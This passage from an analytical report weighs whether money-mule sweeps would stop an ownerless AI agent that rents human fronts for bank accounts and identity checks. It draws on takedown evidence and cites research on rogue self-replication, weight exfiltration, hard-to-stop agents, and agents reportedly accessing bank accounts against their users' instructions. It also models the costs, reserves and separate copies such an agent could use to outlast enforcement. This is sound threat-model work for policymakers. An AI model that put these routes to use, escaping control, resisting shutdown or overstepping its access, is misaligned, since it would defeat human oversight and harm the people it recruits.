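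Very few dealers seemed to move. Of those who had sold only on the closed markets, 8 per cent were selling on the two surviving ones 12 weeks later. Many others may have returned under new names, which the researchers could not trace. Among dealers who had sold only on the surviving markets, 25 per cent were absent after four weeks. The operation did not necessarily drive them all out, because dealers often leave within months anyway.

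Prices did not rise, as they probably would have if the remaining dealers had thought their work was much riskier. The same test would be useful for mules, but neither Europol nor the Justice Department has published what recruiters paid them before and after a sweep.

*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, a statistical study of 39 markets, estimated that the police operation Onymous reduced the number of sellers by 627, while the closure of Evolution, the largest market, reduced it by 910. Evolution's closure was not part of a police operation, so losing a place to trade can deter sellers at least as much as a police raid. Large markets kept appearing, though. Archetyp, the target of a later police operation, had more than half a million users and 17,000 listings, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*.

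### How far the results apply to mules

Crackdowns on money mules probably have smaller effects than these. Police seized about half of all booters in one day and reduced attacks by 20 to 40 per cent at most. Even if all the mules in EMMA 9 had been British, they would have made up only about 6 per cent of the Financial Conduct Authority's count for that year. If the effect shrank in proportion, a sweep of that size would reduce muling by 2 to 5 per cent for a few weeks.

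A mule is also more like a booter's web address than its operator, because losing one inconveniences the criminals behind it, but they can replace it while they remain free. Losing a mule is worse in one respect. A booter's operator can buy another address within hours, but a person whom banks have flagged may struggle to open another account, in which case the recruiter has to persuade someone else.

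The finding that the second wave of crackdowns achieved less than the first may not apply to money mules either. The same few operators faced both waves and could prepare for the second, but most mules caught in one year's sweep had not been mules during the previous one, so they had not learned from it.

The advertising results are relevant to unwitting mules, who also misunderstand what they are doing. But police can show a warning when someone searches for a booter, whereas people who answer fake job advertisements are not searching for ways to launder money. Banks may have a better opportunity to warn them when they are about to forward a suspicious payment.

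The short-lived effect of crackdowns is the finding most likely to apply to mules. Booters have a few dozen operators and drug markets have thousands of dealers, yet both recovered within about three months of even the most effective operations. Mule networks should recover at least as quickly, because they already replace most of their mules every month. Closing a shared meeting place may also help against mule networks, since recruiters need somewhere to find people. That would be a reason to target the social media accounts and fake job advertisements recruiters use, which could affect many future mules at once.

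Banks could check these predictions. Researchers could detect a six-week fall in attacks because they had weekly counts. If a group of banks counted the accounts that received fraudulent payments each week, researchers could apply the same kind of model to mules.

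## What the record predicts for an AI agent without an owner

Sweeps like EMMA and the US Initiative would make human fronts somewhat more expensive and less reliable, but they would probably not stop an ownerless AI agent from renting them. This forecast relies on analogy, because nobody seems to have documented an ownerless AI agent using a money mule.

### The forecasting question

Suppose an ownerless agent can pay its own running costs but needs people to act as fronts by holding bank accounts, signing contracts or proving their identity for it. Suppose also that police and banks run a sweep every year on the scale of EMMA 9. The sweep would have cut the agent off, at least for a while, if at some point that year the agent went 30 days without a usable front. If it always had a front but paid more or lost accounts more often, the sweep would only have raised its costs.

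A sweep of that size would miss most fronts. EMMA 9's total in 2023 was about 6 per cent of the roughly 183,000 mules that the Financial Conduct Authority's figures imply for Britain that year. If police had a 6 per cent chance of finding each front, an agent with 20 would lose about one on average and have a 29 per cent chance (0.94<sup>20</sup>) of losing none. Actual losses would be more clustered, because police follow transfers between accounts and one front could lead them to the others. Still, if the agent can keep recruiting, the chance of a 30-day gap is probably below one in ten.

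### Earning and holding money

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, described a scenario in which AI agents that nobody controls earn money, for example through online fraud, then buy computing power and copy themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale.

In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether models could carry out many of the necessary steps. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises some of the results. The models, which are now well out of date, could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread by themselves and, where security was simple, copy out their own weights (the numbers that make up a model). They had more trouble passing identity checks, which a human front would help with.

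Cryptocurrency reduces the need for a front, because anyone or anything with a wallet's secret key can spend the money in it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is almost the same as acquiring resources, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a rogue AI could fund itself through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, which have brought North Korea billions of dollars.

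According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent can fund itself if its expected revenue at least equals its costs, which include running the AI model, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. The paper cites one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. It also cites a developer's claim that its model costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that price, an agent running nonstop would spend about $168 a week on the model, so $200 would barely cover it.

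In April 2026 Qu and colleagues still saw little evidence that agents could support themselves for long, and wrote that no fully self-sovereign agents existed yet. They cited a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only about 2.5 per cent of freelance projects. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the test is weak evidence of what they could earn now.

Some agents already hold money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a paper about agents that outlive their owners, describes Spore.fun, an experiment whose agents have their own wallets and issue digital tokens to pay their costs and create successors. Some have died out under market pressure. Qu and colleagues note that most such agents are fragile because they rely on a single source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies.

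An agent might also use other people's computers instead of paying for its own. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) describes a malicious agent that looked for exposed AI models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Somebody may well have been directing it, but an ownerless agent could in principle raise money the same way without hiring anyone.

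### Shutting an agent down

Several of these works doubt that authorities could stop an AI that had already spread. METR thought they would struggle, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* argued that shutting down servers would no longer work once an AI could replicate reliably. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that there would be "no single off switch", although the most capable models may need specialised hardware. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that nobody would have the power to enforce a shutdown everywhere.

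Qu and colleagues describe the problem as a race in which a family of agents survives if it starts new copies faster than authorities take old ones down. A mule network similarly survives if it replaces people faster than police remove them. Qu and colleagues expect control by cloud companies and governments to make such agents rarer but not to prevent them. They think legal liability would deter law-abiding developers more than anonymous or malicious ones.

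*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet does not make an agent independent, because whoever runs its servers can switch them off. Qu and colleagues accept this for an agent that has money but cannot yet copy itself. The disagreement is about agents that can move between hosts. No authority seems to have faced such an agent that supported itself.

Servers therefore matter more to an agent's survival than bank accounts do. An agent would need a human front to survive only if it could not get computing power without one, for example because every available provider checked its customers' identities.

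### Agents that already hire people

AI agents can already hire strangers. RentAHuman, an online market that opened in February 2026, lets them post paid tasks and advertises more than 787,000 profiles. The company says on its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator that its experiments, including an AI-managed laundromat, help it learn how agents hire workers and spend money.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings public on 20 February 2026. Ninety-nine came through channels meant for software, although a person may have been directing the software. The median price was $25 per worker. One listing offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and attracted 35 applications. The paper called it "textbook money-mule recruitment" but attributed account fraud on the site to human operators. The listing is the closest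 known case to an AI agent recruiting mules, and it probably had a person behind it.

By 31 May the market was still small. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine tasks, 72 of them labelled as requested by an agent or bot. More than half of the tasks had already been cancelled, and two rival markets had one listing between them. About 31 per cent of the tasks asked workers to prove their identity, and 24 per cent asked them to use or verify an account they held elsewhere, though not necessarily a bank account.

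The labels may understate how many requesters were agents. In February the site had labelled 300 of the 303 requesters "human", including all those that posted through software channels. Workers therefore had no reliable way to tell whether an employer was a person.

Most agents that hire people seem to have owners. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that they usually work for a company or developer. Mehta and Deshkumar described one agent that, apparently without human review, asked for a delivery to a named person in Barcelona. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) quotes what seems to be the same listing, a request for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David".

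An agent might also get access to a bank account without hiring anyone. In October 2026, *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cited sources at several banks who said agents had acted independently of their users' instructions. Those agents had owners, but a customer who gives an agent access to an account could become an unwitting front without any contact from a recruiter.

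### How an agent differs from a human-run network

Recruiting takes a criminal's time, whereas software can approach many people at once, at any hour and in many languages. An agent could therefore replace lost fronts with less effort, which would make sweeps less effective. But mass recruitment is easier to notice. On RentAHuman, 42 per cent of listings posted by software appeared within a minute of another, compared with 17 per cent of those posted through the website.

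The number of fronts an agent needs depends on how much money it moves. The Spanish network that police broke up in July 2026 moved about €1.4 million per front man. An agent that spent $168 a week would need less than $9,000 a year, which could pass through one account. Police would have to find that one front among hundreds of thousands of mules, so sweeps are less effective against an agent that needs few fronts. If police did find it, though, the agent would lose all its banking, while a network with 20 fronts would lose a twentieth of its banking if one were caught.

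Remote hiring changes less, because gangs already do it. The Latvian courier, for example, never met his employer. An agent would have to hire everyone remotely, so a captured front could tell detectives even less, and sweeps would be slightly less effective. Fronts whom nobody supervises in person might also steal the agent's money, with or without a sweep.

The largest difference is that police cannot arrest an AI agent. Catching mules sometimes leads detectives to the people who hired them, but if an ownerless agent did the hiring, there might be nobody to find. Krook argues that an AI cannot have criminal intent and that the people it hires may not know they are taking part in a crime, so it could be unclear whether anyone is responsible. Singapore's negligence offence could still apply to a careless front. Even so, the lack of an organiser makes sweeps much less effective.

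Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer self-funding agents that pay them a share of the profits, so a person may still profit from some early ones. Arresting a developer who no longer controls the agent will not stop it, but the payments could help investigators find its accounts.

Cryptocurrency also makes sweeps less effective. Some AI services and cloud providers accept it, so an agent could pay them without a bank account. The core members of the Dutch phishing groups mostly wanted cash, which an AI agent has little use for. The agent would still need a front to deal with landlords, suppliers or others who insist on a bank transfer or a verified identity. Sweeps would therefore hinder an agent with business in the physical world more than one that only buys computing power.

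### Replacing 122 fronts a year

Consider a larger agent that needs 20 live accounts at all times, each of which lasts 60 days:

20 × 365 ÷ 60 ≈ 122 replacements a year

That is about one recruit every three days. The effort depends on how many people the agent must approach to find each one. If the number of available recruits falls by a fraction *f*, and the agent keeps approaching people at random, it has to approach 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as many people. A 10 per cent fall increases the effort by 11 per cent, and a 50 per cent fall doubles it.

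The table assumes that one in 20 people agrees at first and that each approach takes 15 minutes. It compares a human recruiter who costs $20 an hour with an AI that costs $1. These figures are invented, except for the AI's cost, which matches the one Qu and colleagues cite.

| Fall in available recruits | People approached per year | Hours | Cost with a human recruiter | Cost with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
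| None | 2,440 | 610 | $12,200 | $610 |
| 10% | about 2,710 | about 680 | about $13,600 | about $680 |
| 50% | 4,880 | 1,220 | $24,400 | $1,220 |

Losing half of the available recruits adds about $12,000 a year to the human network's costs and about $600 to the AI agent's. Even the 10 per cent fall may be optimistic, because the booter results suggested that a sweep the size of EMMA 9 would reduce muling by only 2 to 5 per cent for a few weeks.

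The agent would probably spend far more on paying fronts than on finding them. At $500 each, 122 fronts would cost $61,000 a year. If fear of prosecution led people to demand 20% more, the agent would pay an extra $12,200 a year. That is about 20 times what it would spend on extra searching if recruits fell by half. Deterrence could therefore hurt an AI agent mainly by raising the price of fronts.

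Closing accounts sooner would also cost the agent more than making recruits scarcer would. If banks cut the life of an account from 60 days to 30, the agent would need about 243 replacements a year and have to pay twice as many people. Banks would have to keep this up all year, since a three-month sweep would shorten the life of only some accounts.

These calculations assume that the agent can always find more people to approach. If it had already approached everyone it could reach, a 50 per cent fall could leave it with places it couldn't fill, however much more work it did. But 122 people a year is tiny compared with the Financial Conduct Authority's count of mules in Britain.

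### The case that enforcement would do better against AI

Governments might try much harder to stop a rogue AI than they have to stop money mules. The sweeps ran for at most a few months a year. Shortening the life of every account would require police and banks to work together all year, and a threat that alarmed the public could lead them to do that.

Police could also concentrate on one agent's fronts rather than on mules in general. Spanish police identified 67 front men that way in their July 2026 case. A similar investigation might find all 20 of an agent's fronts and close their accounts within days. That is the most plausible way for an agent to go 30 days without a front, although it would take a long investigation, not a sweep.

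Some people who would lend an account to a stranger might refuse to lend it to a rogue AI, and others might report the offer. If many people did so, the number of recruits could fall by more than any sweep has reduced it. But people can refuse for this reason only if they know who is asking, and many mules already believe false stories about their employers. The number of profiles on RentAHuman also suggests that many people do not object to working for an AI, though they might object to one that has escaped control.

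Markets could remove some of the offers before anyone sees them. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on their 303 listings. The rules flagged 52, and the researchers had judged 51 of those abusive. They expected more careful posters to get past such rules, so screening would be only a first barrier.

Action on computing providers is the strongest part of this case, because a gang that loses its accounts can wait a few months, but an agent that loses its computing power stops running. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations limit how much their agents can spend and how many copies can run, which would help before an agent escaped. If providers also checked who their customers were, an agent without a front might be unable to rent a server. Sweeps could then threaten its survival,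 whereas without those checks they would mostly disrupt its banking.

### The case that enforcement would do worse

Enforcement has had little visible effect on the supply of mules, even when the recruiters were people whom police could arrest. It might achieve less against an agent that had copied itself. Each copy could use different fronts, so closing one set of accounts would leave the others open. An agent could also record when it lost each front and adjust its behaviour, whereas people who leave a criminal network take what they have learned with them.

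If the agent earned its money honestly, its fronts would be harder to detect because no victim would report them. Their accounts might then last much longer than 60 days. If each lasted a year, the agent with 20 accounts would need 20 replacements a year instead of 122.

The law might not help either. Agencies warn mules by letter that their transfers are helping a fraud, which would be untrue if there were no fraud. They would need another reason to act, such as a false statement to the bank or a new offence of acting as a front for an AI. Krook proposes holding people hired by an agent strictly liable for widely known risks, which would make prosecution easier but could punish people the agent had deceived.

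Authorities might not realise that an agent has no owner, and may spend months looking for one. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. Many of those people may have run large numbers of agents, but the gap shows how hard it can be to establish who, if anyone, is responsible for an agent.

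An agent could also survive a temporary shortage of fronts on a small reserve. At $168 a week, about $1,000 in cryptocurrency would cover six weeks of running costs, which is roughly how long the effect of the largest booter takedown lasted. An agent with employees or premises would need a much larger reserve, and the people it owed might not wait to be paid.

The pessimistic case is stronger for a small agent that earns and spends its money online, because it may hardly need fronts. The optimistic case is stronger for an agent that moves large sums through banks and has to rent computing power from companies that check their customers. Even with that kind of agent, police would probably do better to investigate its accounts all year than to add them to an annual sweep.
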